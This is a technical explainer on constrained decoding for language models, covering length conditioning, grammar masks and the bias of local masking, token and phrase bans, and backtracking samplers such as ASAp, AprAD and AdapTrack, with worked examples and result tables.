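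Exact search at a fixed length was too slow beyond 12 tokens, and ordinary translations often need 30 or more. On short test sentences, the 12-token modes scored 47.9 on BLEURT, a trained metric that compares meaning. The modes found with no length rule, many of which were empty, scored 27.7. The six-token modes also scored 27.7, so setting the length too short brought no improvement.

### Blocking the end token

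Yoshida and colleagues had to use beam search at realistic lengths, and simply banning the end token worked less well there than conditioning. The simplest way to get a text of a given length is to block the end token until that length and then force it. But beam search ranks partial texts by their probability so far, ignoring how hard they will be to finish. When the end token is forced, every candidate may be in the middle of a sentence.

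To condition on the length instead, the decoder needs to know how likely each partial text is to end at the right place. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a next token, given that the finished text will have the attribute, is

P(next | prefix, attribute) = P(next | prefix) × P(attribute | prefix + next) / P(attribute | prefix)

Multiplying these probabilities over all steps cancels the intermediate terms. After taking logarithms and dropping a constant, the score of a partial text is

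log P(prefix) + log P(attribute | prefix)

The last term is the logarithm of the prefix's future validity, the probability that the unconstrained model would go on to satisfy the constraint. Computing it exactly would require considering every possible continuation, so they trained a small classifier network to estimate it. The classifier takes the translation model's internal state and a possible next token, and predicts how many tokens remain. They trained it on the translation model's own outputs and, during decoding, applied it only to the 500 most probable tokens at each step.

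They compared the two methods on Chinese–English translation, setting the target length as a multiple of the human translation's length. The table gives BLEURT scores for a beam size of 5.

| Target length / reference length | End token blocked | Guided by classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
| 0.9 | 56.2 | 61.5 |
| 1.0 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
| 1.1 | 60.2 | 64.1 |
| 1.2 | 59.3 | 63.4 |

In one selected example, the source says that rain isn't helping the situation. Required to write 16 tokens, the decoder with the blocked end token produced *Andrada said: "It's raining that doesn't.* The guided decoder wrote a complete sentence, *Andrada said: "It does not help improve the situation."* The translation model gave the complete sentence a probability about 9,000 times higher, so the first decoder had failed to find it. Over the whole test set at the reference length, the guided decoder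 found the more probable text for 62.5% of sentences and the one with the blocked end token for 26.4%.

The difference hardly showed in BLEU scores, which were 17.3 for the guided search and 17.4 for the blocked one. Yoshida and colleagues think this is because BLEU doesn't penalize a broken-off ending much. A wider beam helps the blocked search. At a beam of 20, the BLEURT gap at the reference length narrowed from 4.0 points to 3.1, and with an unlimited beam both methods would return the same text. A working translation system would also have to predict the length.

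### Conditioning LLaMA-7B on quality

A length rule can't fix LLaMA-7B's other bad modes, because a copied prompt can have any length. Yoshida and colleagues therefore conditioned on a rough measure of quality. They had LLaMA-7B answer 14,000 instructions and scored the answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. They labelled an answer good if it wasn't empty and its score passed a threshold, and trained a classifier to predict that label from a partial answer. They then compared beam search guided by the classifier with ordinary beam search on 248 new instructions.

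| Judge | Preferred guided answer | Tie | Preferred ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human raters | 55.0% | 14.6% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4 | 56.9% | 16.9% | 26.2% |
| Reward model | 64.9% | 17.0% | 18.1% |

The reward model's evaluation is partly circular, because its scores also produced the labels for training the classifier. The human ratings are better evidence, and they show that LLaMA-7B could give more useful answers than ordinary beam search found, without any change to its parameters. Avoiding empty replies explains only part of the gain. Where ordinary beam search gave a nonempty answer, the reward model scored the guided answer higher in 59.9% of cases and the ordinary one higher in 19%.

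The test gives weaker evidence about whether good answers rank just below a few bad ones. The threshold classed 82.4% of LLaMA-7B's answers as bad, so the classifier also steered the decoder away from mediocre answers. Yoshida and colleagues call the result suggestive and say they would have preferred labels that marked only degenerate outputs. They also used a compressed version of the model to save memory. All five models in their study produced English, and all were much smaller than the largest public models of 2023.

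The mode may be less of a problem for newer chatbots. *Making the Most of your Model* points out that training on human ratings can make a chatbot's answers much less varied. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet about language processing 20 times in July 2023, 18 replies began with "Upon". If a model concentrates its probability on a few good answers, a blank or a refusal needs a much higher probability to become the mode. But Yoshida expects developers to want more varied answers from better chatbots, and that variety would make bad modes more likely again.

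## Grammar masks and the distribution they sample from, from 2023

A grammar mask can return complete, valid output in which some answers appear far more often than the model's own probabilities would suggest, a problem that is harder to notice than an endless run of whitespace. This happens because the mask checks only whether a valid text is still possible, not how likely the model is to write one.

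### From a grammar to a mask

A grammar is a list of rules for building texts out of smaller parts. A JSON schema for an object with one true-or-false field might become two rules:

object → {"ok": value}

value → true | false

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) enforces such rules with an incremental parser, a program that reads a text piece by piece and keeps track of which rules could still apply. Each step works like this:

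1. The parser reads the text so far. After {"ok": it expects a value.
2. The decoder checks, for every token in the vocabulary, whether the text could still grow into a valid one with that token added. Here "true", "false" and "t" pass, while "yes" and "}" fail.
3. The decoder masks the failing tokens and picks one of the rest.
4. The parser reads the new token, and the cycle repeats.

If the grammar allows nesting, the parser also keeps a stack, which is a list of the brackets it still has to close.

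The mask depends only on which strings the grammar allows. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, proved that two grammars for the same set of strings produce the same mask after every prefix, although one may take much longer to parse. Rewriting the rules can therefore speed up decoding, but it changes the output probabilities only if it also changes the set of allowed strings, as Outlines did when it restricted whitespace.

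### Two distributions over valid texts

At each step, local masking divides the probability of the chosen token by the feasible mass α, the total probability of the allowed tokens. As *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* points out, a valid text y of T tokens therefore comes out with probability

Q(y) = P(y) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

The conditional distribution, which rejection sampling would produce, gives it

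P(y | valid) = P(y) / Z

Here Z, the total probability of all valid texts, is the same for every valid text, but the product of feasible masses can differ between them. Local masking gives the largest boost to texts that pass through points where the model put most of its probability on forbidden tokens.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest example. A model writes two letters, each A or B, with all four texts equally likely, and the constraint bans AA.

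| Text | Model | Feasible masses | Local masking | Conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/4 | 1, then banned | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 1/4 | 1 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| BA | 1/4 | 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| BB | 1/4 | 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The mask removes nothing at the first step, so half of all texts begin with A. After an A it allows only B, so AB also receives the probability that AA had. AB would still make up half of all texts even if the model gave B a probability of only 0.0001 after A. The conditional distribution would then give AB a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so local masking would produce it about 5,000 times as often as it should.

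Greedy decoding has the same weakness. If A has a probability of 0.51 at the first step, greedy decoding always returns AB, even though BA and BB are each thousands of times more probable.

The number of texts a rule forbids does not reliably predict how much the rule distorts the distribution. Melcer and colleagues also simulated a model that writes three letters, choosing A, B or C with equal probability each time, so all 27 possible texts are equally likely. The probabilities in the next table follow from this set-up and fit the divergences the team measured in 10,000 samples.

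| Permitted texts | Most overproduced text | Local masking | Conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except AAA | AAB and AAC (each) | 1/18 | 1/26 |
| AAC and all texts that begin with B or C | AAC | 1/3 | 1/19 |
| AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA | BAA | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| AAA and BAA | None | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last rule forbids 25 of the 27 texts but causes no distortion, because a text that starts with A and one that starts with B are equally unlikely to be permitted.

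A very low feasible mass can also leave the relative odds of valid answers unchanged. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives a toy example in which the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return a JSON object with a single "answer" field. The feasible mass starts near zero because the model would normally begin with prose. Under the mask, the model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, while x is 14. But every valid text begins with the same `{"answer":"`, so the small masses along that prefix raise the probability of every valid answer by the same factor. Unless the model is much less likely to close the object after 27 than after 14, the conditional distribution would favor 27 too. The error probably comes from the format, which left no room for working before the answer.

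### A binary string that should end in 1

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the distortion in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends with a 1, and without a constraint its output did so about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allows only 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. Eight of these strings end in 1, so an output could satisfy both the request and the grammar, but only 30% of the model's outputs ended in 1.

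The model starts with 0 and with 1 about equally often, and the mask allows both. After a 0, however, the only valid string left is 00000. The mask forces four more zeros and then the end token, even though the model's chance of stopping after a run of zeros is 1 in 100 million, according to Park and colleagues' diagram of its probabilities.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, work through a version in which the model chooses every digit at random, so each five-digit string has a probability of 1/32. For 00000, the feasible mass is 1 at the first digit and 1/2 at each of the other four, so their product is 1/16. Local masking divides the string's probability by this product, which raises it from 1/32 to 1/2. Under the conditional distribution, the string's probability is 1/17.

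The first digit explains only part of Mixtral's failure. If half of its outputs were 00000, about 60% of the others ended in 1, still well below 90%. A likely reason is that the prompt didn't mention the five-digit limit. The model may have written a 0 in fifth place as it would in the middle of a longer string, and the mask then ended the text there.

### Future validity

Local masking leaves out future validity, the chance of ending with a valid text, which Yoshida and colleagues' classifier estimated for a length constraint. For grammars, Park and colleagues call it expected future grammaticality. If Φ(v) is the future validity after adding token v, the conditional distribution picks v with probability

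p(v) × Φ(v) / Σ_u p(u) × Φ(u)

Local masking uses the same formula but sets Φ to 1 for every allowed token and 0 for every forbidden one. In the two-letter example, the actual value of Φ is 1/2 after A and 1 after B, so the text should begin with A only one time in three.

Alpay and Senturk proved that local masking is exact at a given step if and only if future validity is the same for all allowed tokens, even if it is low. In the three-letter example that permits only AAA and BAA, future validity is 1/9 after either first letter, so masking is exact at the first step.

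Local masking can also go wrong at a step where the mask removes nothing. In Alpay and Senturk's example, the only valid texts are "a" and "ba". The model begins with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40% of the time. After "a" it stops with probability 0.1, and after "b" it writes the required "a" with probability 0.01. Local masking returns "ba" in 40% of runs, but the conditional distribution gives it only 6.25%.

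The total variation distance measures such gaps. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the "ba" example it is 0.34. Alpay and Senturk show that at a single step it can't exceed √(½ ln Γ), where Γ is the highest future validity among the allowed tokens divided by the lowest. This confirms that small differences in future validity do little harm. But the limit exceeds 1 once Γ passes about 7.4, so it is useless in their own example, where Γ is 10.

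Small errors can add up over many steps. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, consider texts of 30 binary digits, each a 1 with probability 0.7, under a rule that allows at most 15 ones. Under local masking, ones appear at the usual rate until all 15 are used, typically after about 21 digits, and the remaining digits are zeros. In the conditional distribution, every digit is a 1 with probability 0.48, so the ones are spread evenly through the text. The distance between the two distributions is 0.91. A cap on how often a story may use a certain word would probably have a similar effect: the word would appear at its normal rate early on and then not at all.

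Nie and colleagues could calculate future validity exactly for this digit rule in under a millisecond by working backward from the end of the text. Two obstacles make this impossible in general.

One difficulty is the grammar. Nie and colleagues proved that computing future validity is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a fast way to do that. Their proof uses a model that picks every symbol at random with equal probability. The future validity of a first symbol is then the fraction of strings that are valid, among all strings of the required length that begin with that symbol. A fast method for computing future validity could therefore be used to count the strings of a given length that any context-free grammar allows, a problem already known to be #P-complete.

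The other obstacle is the language model. Counting is easy for grammars that give each string only one parse, as JSON's does, so the hardness proof has little bearing on JSON. But as Park and colleagues explain, a neural network's probability for each token depends on all the text before it. The decoder therefore can't split the sum over all continuations into smaller sums and reuse them.

Methods that correct the distortion have to approximate future validity or avoid the need for it. For example, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses repeated sampling, *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* uses a simpler statistical model, and Özgü and colleagues use a small network that takes the parser's state as input.

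### Measurements with Qwen3-8B

Nie and colleagues measured the gap in a real model using constraints with few enough valid texts to list them all. The first constraint allows strings of balanced parentheses up to 16 characters long and nested at most three deep, of which there are 988. With Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the total variation distance between the local masking distribution and the conditional distribution was 0.996, so the two hardly overlapped.

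Nie and colleagues also report a distance of 0.418 for the same bracket strings, measured on a toy language model that they used to compare ways of correcting the distortion. Their headline improvement, a 97% reduction from 0.418 to 0.014, is therefore for the toy model. The 0.418 was also higher than the average over ten random versions of that model, which was 0.32. Local masking made the toy model's strings too long and too deeply nested. They averaged 5.9 characters, compared with 2.8 in the conditional distribution.

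Nie and colleagues then calculated both distributions for Qwen3-8B on five small sets of JSON texts.

| Valid texts | Total variation distance | Example of the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | The status "error" gets 27% instead of 8% |
| 4 | 0.42 | Type "b" gets 44% instead of 2% |
| 18 | 0.17 | Probability shifts between the values of two fields |
| 24 | 0.68 | The most common request is for "api" instead of "metrics" |
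| 2,000 | 0.24 | The code 000 with the flag set to true gets 12% instead of 1% |

A program that reads the status field would get "error" about three times as often as the conditional distribution implies. The distance doesn't rise steadily with the number of valid texts. It depends on the prompt, but Nie and colleagues tried three wordings for each of the four smaller sets and found that it averaged 0.41 and never fell below 0.12.

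Speculative decoding, which many systems use to generate text faster, doesn't remove the distortion. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Developers value the method because it leaves the large model's distribution unchanged. Nie and colleagues proved that when a mask is on, it preserves the locally masked distribution instead. In 33 tests with models from four families, the samples were within 0.007 of that prediction.

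All these measurements use tiny sets of valid texts. A schema with a free-text field allows far too many texts to list, so the size of the gap in everyday use is unknown.

### Whether the conditional distribution is a better target

A large distance shows that local masking and the conditional distribution give different outputs, but not which outputs are better. In a second run on the bracket strings, with a prompt that asked for brackets, the distance was even larger, at 0.99995. But the conditional distribution gave more than 99.99999% of its probability to the empty string, which counts as balanced. A perfect sampler from that distribution would therefore return a blank nearly every time, while local masking at least writes some brackets. Qwen3-8B wrote valid strings so rarely that rejection sampling would need about 70 million draws on average to get one, and it would almost always be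 blank.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* reports a similar problem with beam search. One of its tasks was to extract facts from a passage and write them in a fixed format with special markers. Because a passage may contain no facts, the grammar allowed an empty answer. For LLaMA models of every size tested, the top result was consistently empty. The paper suggests that the format was so unnatural for LLaMA that a full answer could score lower than the end token.

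Length normalization kept the empty answer from ranking first, but only in an unusually strong form. With LLaMA-13B, dividing the score by the number of tokens, or even by its square, still left the empty answer on top, while raising the exponent to 2.5 was enough. Instruction tuning also helped. Vicuna-13B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-13B, gave a nonempty top answer 46% of the time without length normalization.

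The conditional distribution can also misrepresent a single field. Suppose that Qwen3-8B usually follows the status "error" with a message, but the schema has no field for one. Few texts with "error" would then be valid, so the conditional distribution would give "error" a low probability for a reason unrelated to the status itself. Its share would fall from 27% to 8% if the model were about a quarter as likely to finish with a valid text after "error" as after the other statuses. The 27% from local masking would then be the better estimate of the probability the model assigns to an error.

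Park and colleagues got mixed results on programming problems. They had Mistral-7B write 2,000 programs for each problem, once with local masking and once with a method that gradually approaches the conditional distribution. On one problem, local masking gave 12 correct programs and the other method gave 1,588. On another, local masking gave 363 and the other method gave 69, because the other method was converging slowly and the bias of local masking happened to favor the most likely program.

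### Tokens that straddle grammar boundaries

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) points out that a decoder has to handle both tokens that span several units of a grammar, such as brackets, numbers and operators, and tokens that cover only part of one. In an example from Özgü and colleagues, a model writing the expression (bvand s t) may produce the operator's first letters, "b" and "v", as separate tokens. The parser doesn't advance until the operator is complete, so the decoder has to record separately that only bvand, bvlshr and bvor are still possible.

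A simpler decoder could allow only tokens that match the grammar's units exactly, but Koo and colleagues warn that this can harm quality. Suppose that a model writing a JSON string assigns a probability of 0.90 to the token `",`, which closes the string and adds a comma, 0.01 to a lone quotation mark, and 0.09 to tokens that continue the string. Without the mask, the string ends here with a probability of 0.91. If the mask rejects `",` because it spans two units, that probability falls to 0.10, and the value will probably run on with text that the model would rarely have written otherwise.

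Correcting for future validity wouldn't fix this. The missing token leads to valid text, so the decoder is enforcing stricter rules than the grammar.

The same text can also be split into tokens in different ways. The string "[[[" may be one token, a double bracket followed by a single one, or three single brackets. To avoid this, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* suggests adding spaces between the brackets in the grammar, but acknowledges that this is unprincipled and depends on the tokenizer. A model learns mostly from text that its tokenizer has split in one standard way. If a mask forces another split, the text looks normal to a reader, but the model has to continue from a token sequence it has seldom seen. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that this kind of misalignment can significantly lower accuracy, and proposes a decoder that enforces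 the grammar while interfering as little as possible with the model's choice of tokens.

Allowing a leading space in the output format can change a model's answer. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 8B to rate the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5, at a temperature of zero. The model gave one rating when the grammar allowed only plain digits and a different one when it allowed only digits with a leading space.

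Hamilton and Mimno then collected about 1.3 million ratings and classifications from eight models. Tokens with a leading space improved performance by 5% to 10%, though the two Phi models hardly changed. Starting the answer on a new line also helped the other three model families, and the leading space then mattered much less. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that the models have learned poorer internal representations of the tokens without a space. Low feasible mass may also contribute, because a model that puts most of its probability on a space before the digit gives little to the plain digits, which are the only tokens the mask allows. If so, a grammar that accepts both forms should reduce the problem.

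## Banned letters and words, and decoders that backtrack, from 2023

Banning a single letter is one of the simplest constraints to state, but local masking handles it badly. Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to write without a given vowel. They paired each of five tasks, such as describing elephants and explaining how to tie a tie, with each of the five vowels, for 25 prompts. At every step, a plain mask removed all tokens that contained the forbidden letter.

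The forbidden letter never appeared, but many words were damaged. Without the letter I, the tie instructions said to fold one end of a "necktube" over the other by about four and a half "unches". Without A, a history of artificial intelligence mentioned the workings of the "brn". The version without U described artificial intelligence as "a field of компьютерная наука" (Russian for "computer science") and wrote Alan Turing's surname in Cyrillic. A review of the Mona Lisa without A used an accented A instead ("Moná Licá"), which the mask treated as a different character. Some texts were much better. The description of elephants without O was mostly normal English, apart from a few words such as "bulbus".

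Prompting alone didn't work either. With the same prompts and no mask, all 25 texts got the lowest possible score for following the rule. Any text containing the banned letter got that score automatically.

### Bans that arrive in the middle of a word

Suppose the model writes "brain" as two tokens, "br" and "ain". The mask allows "br" because it contains no A. The model then gives "ain" a probability of 0.99, but the mask forbids it, so the decoder has to choose an improbable token, perhaps "n". A person would cross out "br" and write "mind", but a decoder with a plain mask can't delete anything. In the terms of the previous section, "br" had a high probability but a low future validity.

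"Unches" probably arose differently, since "inches" starts with the forbidden letter and the mask would have blocked it at once. The sentence still needed a unit of length, so the most probable permitted tokens may have been ones that led to something close to "inches".

A late ban can also produce an error that looks correct. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives the example of a developer who uses version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library, and wants a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The old function, matrix_rank, no longer exists under that name, so a mask that permits only existing functions forbids it.

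| Function | Exists in version 2.0 | Probability without a mask | Probability with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| matrix_rank | No | 57.44% | 0% |
| linalg.matrix_rank | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| matrix_power | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The mask has to allow the token "matrix" because matrix_power is a real function. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59%, but the mask forbids it, so the decoder picks "power" instead. The result is a valid call to a function that raises a matrix to a power, even though the model gave that continuation a very low probability. This error is harder to notice than "brn" because the program may run and return the wrong numbers.

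### Tokens, strings and word forms

OpenAI warns that a model can still produce a word whose token is banned by splitting the word into different tokens. The word "tapestry" has seven places where one token could end and the next begin, so there are up to 2⁷, or 128, ways to split it, depending on which pieces are in the vocabulary. Banning the single token "tapestry" leaves the other splits available. The model rarely uses them otherwise, but the ban raises their probability because they still lead to the word that fits the context.

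Latitude's method of banning a long word's first token can block common words as well as rare ones. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of banning "catatonic", which a tokenizer might split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the token "cat" also blocks the word "cat" and every other word that starts with that token.

A string ban avoids both problems by checking the text instead of the tokens. After each step, the decoder converts the tokens to characters and looks for the forbidden string, so it doesn't matter how the model has split the word. But the check can recognize "catatonic" only once most or all of it is there, so the ban takes effect late. A decoder that forbids "cat" as a word also has to wait for the next character, because the word could turn out to be "catalog". Melcer and colleagues' methods assume that no later text can undo an error, so a ban on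 the word "cat" has to include the space or punctuation mark after it.

Even a string ban doesn't cover other forms of the same word. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) studied translation from English into Czech, where words have many endings. Users usually give a forbidden word in its dictionary form, so the systems could still produce it with a different ending. Training a system on forbidden words without their endings made the bans more effective, but the problem persisted in many cases.

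### Thousands of banned phrases

Paech and colleagues wanted to remove the clichés that make machine-written fiction easy to recognize. In stories by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often as in human text. They compiled lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 overused words and phrases and compared ways of suppressing them. GPT-5, another language model, graded the writing from 0 to 100.

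Without any ban, Gemma scored 67.8. Banning tokens with a logit bias of −100 lowered the score to 28 with the longest list. The text became repetitive and incoherent, with spelling and grammar mistakes. Paech and colleagues consider token bans unusable even with 2,000 patterns, probably because so many bans remove the first pieces of many ordinary words.

Their own decoder lets the model finish a forbidden phrase and then goes back:

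1. After each new token, search the text for a forbidden pattern.
2. If there is one, return to the token where the pattern began.
3. Multiply that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
4. Draw again, leaving out tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's.
5. If the same token comes up again, let the phrase stand, to avoid an endless loop.

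The strength setting matters when a word on the list has no good substitute. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "Mural", 0.0005. With s at 0.2, the decoder divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, which still leaves it about 20 times as probable as "Mural". If the cutoff in step 4 is one tenth, "Mural" drops out and the essay is about tapestry, whereas with s at 1 it would probably be about murals.

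At full strength, this decoder removed every listed pattern, and its writing scored slightly above the unconstrained baseline. It still lowers the probability of other words that share a first token with the forbidden phrase, but only at the position where the phrase appeared. Names are especially easy to replace. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the model has many alternatives to "Elara", such as "Nadia" and "Freya", and nothing earlier in the story depends on the choice. The decoder can also search for sentence patterns, and it eliminated the "not X, but Y" construction from the output of a small Qwen model.

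Backtracking cut the tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, since most users would ban far fewer phrases. They also trained Gemma on the substitutions the decoder found. The trained model needed no backtracking, avoided 83% to 92% of the patterns, and scored within about one point of the baseline on quality. A language model assigned all these quality scores, and Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the test with human raters.

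### Starting over after an error

Rejection sampling restarts from the beginning after an error, so the number of tries it needs depends on how often errors occur. If each token has a probability p of breaking the rule, a text of d tokens follows the rule with probability (1 − p)^d, and the decoder needs 1 / (1 − p)^d tries on average.

| Chance of an error per token | Average tries for a clean text of 200 tokens |
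|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 7.5 |
| 5% | About 28,500 |
| 10% | About 1.4 billion |

The decoder can save some work by abandoning a text at its first error. If each token has a 1% chance of being an error, the decoder generates about 650 tokens on average for each error-free text of 200 tokens. At 10%, the method is impractical even with this saving, and a ban on the letter E could lead to error rates that high because many ordinary English words contain it.

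ASAp, short for adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures, learns from its failures. Melcer and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Draw a text without a mask until it ends or breaks the rule.
2. If it breaks the rule, subtract its probability from every prefix that leads to it, without changing the relative odds of all other texts.
3. Start again from the beginning with the new probabilities.

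In the earlier example, a model writes two letters, all four texts are equally likely, and AA is forbidden. If the first draw is AA, ASAp subtracts its probability of 1/4 from the 1/2 for texts that start with A. The next draw then starts with A with probability 1/3, which is correct. ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the forbidden probability. When a vowel is banned, there are countless possible errors, and ASAp can rule out each one only after drawing it, so it is hardly faster than rejection sampling.

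The original version by Park and colleagues never breaks the rule, because it also uses a mask. It first assumes that every allowed prefix has a future validity of 1, as local masking does. After finishing each text, it works backward from the end and lowers these estimates by the probability that the mask removed. In the example with five-digit binary strings, a single draw of 00000 lowers the estimate for an initial 0 from 1 to about 4 in 10 billion, so the decoder will almost never start with 0 again. The estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them over many draws. However, the first text comes from local masking, so a user who wants only one answer gains nothing unless the decoder discards some texts first.

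### Going back part of the way

Melcer and colleagues point out that local masking and ASAp can be seen as the same algorithm with different rules for going back. Local masking deletes only the offending token, while their version of ASAp deletes everything. They propose a compromise called approximately aligned decoding, or AprAD:

1. Write without a mask until a token breaks the rule.
2. Subtract the offending text's probability from its prefixes, as ASAp does.
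3. Go through the text from the first token, and keep each token with a probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one. If the new one is higher, always keep it.
4. At the first token that fails this test, delete it and everything after it. Replace it with a token whose probability has risen, and continue writing from there.

Suppose the model gave "br" a probability of 0.6 and all other tokens a combined 0.4. After "brain" breaks the rule, only 1% of the probability of "br" is left, or 0.006. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 raises that to about 0.015. AprAD then keeps "br" with a probability of 0.015/0.6, or about 1 in 40, so it nearly always goes back far enough to choose another word. If the model was almost certain about the earlier words, their probabilities hardly change and the decoder usually keeps them.

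The method isn't exact, because it reconsiders earlier tokens only after an error has occurred. The two-letter example shows how far it gets.

| Method | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| AprAD | 5/12 | 7/24 | 7/24 |
| Rejection sampling and ASAp | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

AprAD removes half of the excess probability of AB. The rest remains because the decoder backtracks only after an error, and sampling A and then B causes no error.

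In the experiment with missing vowels, four AI researchers who had no other part in the evaluation rated the texts without being told which method had produced them. They scored each text's quality from 1 to 5 and how well it followed the rule's intent from 1 to 3. Dropped letters, foreign words, lookalike characters and needless accents lowered the score for intent.

| Method | Quality | Intent | Model calls per output token |
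|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Plain ban | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

ASAp scored low on quality because it ran out of model calls. Melcer and colleagues stopped each text after 2,000 calls and kept only what came before the last error. For tie instructions written without the letter I, that left "To create". Some raters also judged that such fragments broke the rule.

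The study was small, with 100 texts, 25 for each method, and one rater scored each text. The gap in quality between AprAD and the plain ban is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The gap between AprAD and no constraint is too small to mean much. AprAD also produced failures, such as a review of the Mona Lisa, written without the letter A, that credited a painting called the "Lizone Jocundity" to "Leonymus Léonifor de Vinci". Backtracking doesn't help when the text needs a particular name and every form of that name contains the banned letter.

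Errors are much rarer in BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, so every method takes less computation there. Melcer and colleagues used a checker for calls to nonexistent functions and had StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, attempt each task five times. The table covers the 233 tasks, about a fifth of the total, on which the choice of method changed the larger model's output.

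| Method | Correct programs | Programs without an undefined-name error | Model calls per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 21.4% | 83.1% | 1.00 |
| Plain mask | 22.1% | 93.0% | 1.01 |
| AprAD | 25.9% | 97.6% | 1.08 |
| ASAp | 26.1% | 97.6% | 1.56 |

The plain mask prevented more than half of the undefined-name errors but hardly increased the number of correct programs. Many of the functions it substituted were probably wrong for the task, as in the matrix_power example. The differences were smaller over all tasks, with 30.6% of programs correct without a constraint, 30.8% with the plain mask and 31.6% with either of the other methods.

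### Going back before an error occurs

Li, Li and Li's method, AdapTrack, checks after every token, not only after an error, how much of the next token's probability the constraint forbids. It uses the result to lower its estimates of how likely the text so far is to stay valid. It then decides whether to keep each earlier token, using the same ratio of new to old probability as AprAD. In the PyTorch example, AdapTrack finds that the constraint forbids 99.59% of the probability after "matrix_", so it lowers the probability of "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. The decoder therefore keeps "matrix" less than 1% of the time and otherwise switches to another token, such as the start of "linalg". In the two-letter example, it reconsiders A whether or not the next draw is an error, and it produces each valid text with a probability of exactly 1/3.

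In general, AdapTrack isn't exact either. Li and colleagues prove that it preserves the model's relative odds among texts that the decoder has already explored. But AdapTrack assumes that every unexplored branch will be valid, so it overrates those branches.

They tested it with several models. These are the results for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, on its first attempt at each problem:

| Task | No constraint | Plain mask | AdapTrack |
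|---|---|---|---|
| 419 functions with a new prefix in version 2 of TensorFlow | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| 1,000 files from GitHub that use such functions | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval, general programming | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP, general programming | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

Li and colleagues designed the first task to show the problem at its worst. The prompt doesn't specify the version of the TensorFlow library, so the model tends to write the old name, and only the mask contains the information that this name is wrong. The gains of about 4 to 5 points over masking on the general benchmarks are a better guide to everyday programming.

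On the TensorFlow functions, AdapTrack made about 20% more model calls than masking when the old names were valid and 60% more when they weren't. Going back at most eight tokens gave most of the benefit. Checking every possible next token against the constraint is a harder problem. For the general benchmarks, the constraint was a TypeScript type checker, which was too slow for this, so Li and colleagues checked tokens in order of probability and stopped once the remaining ones could hardly matter.

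They also drew 2,000 texts for each of a set of small formal-language problems and measured the KL divergence from the model's distribution, which is larger when two distributions differ more. The measured values include an unknown constant, so only differences between methods are meaningful. The average was 10.0 for AdapTrack, 11.5 for masking and 11.9 for the original version of ASAp. ASAp's guarantee applies to an unlimited number of draws, and 2,000 apparently weren't enough for it to improve on masking on these problems.

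### Weighing several texts against each other

A decoder can also correct the distortion without backtracking, by writing several texts under an ordinary mask and weighting them afterward. This method, called importance sampling, gives each text a weight equal to the product of its feasible masses. In the two-letter example, about 50 of 100 masked texts are AB and 25 each are BA and BB. AB has a weight of 1/2 and the others have a weight of 1, so each ends up with the same total, 25. As *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains, the average weight is also an unbiased estimate of the total probability of all valid texts. Here it is 0.75, which matches the three valid texts out of four.

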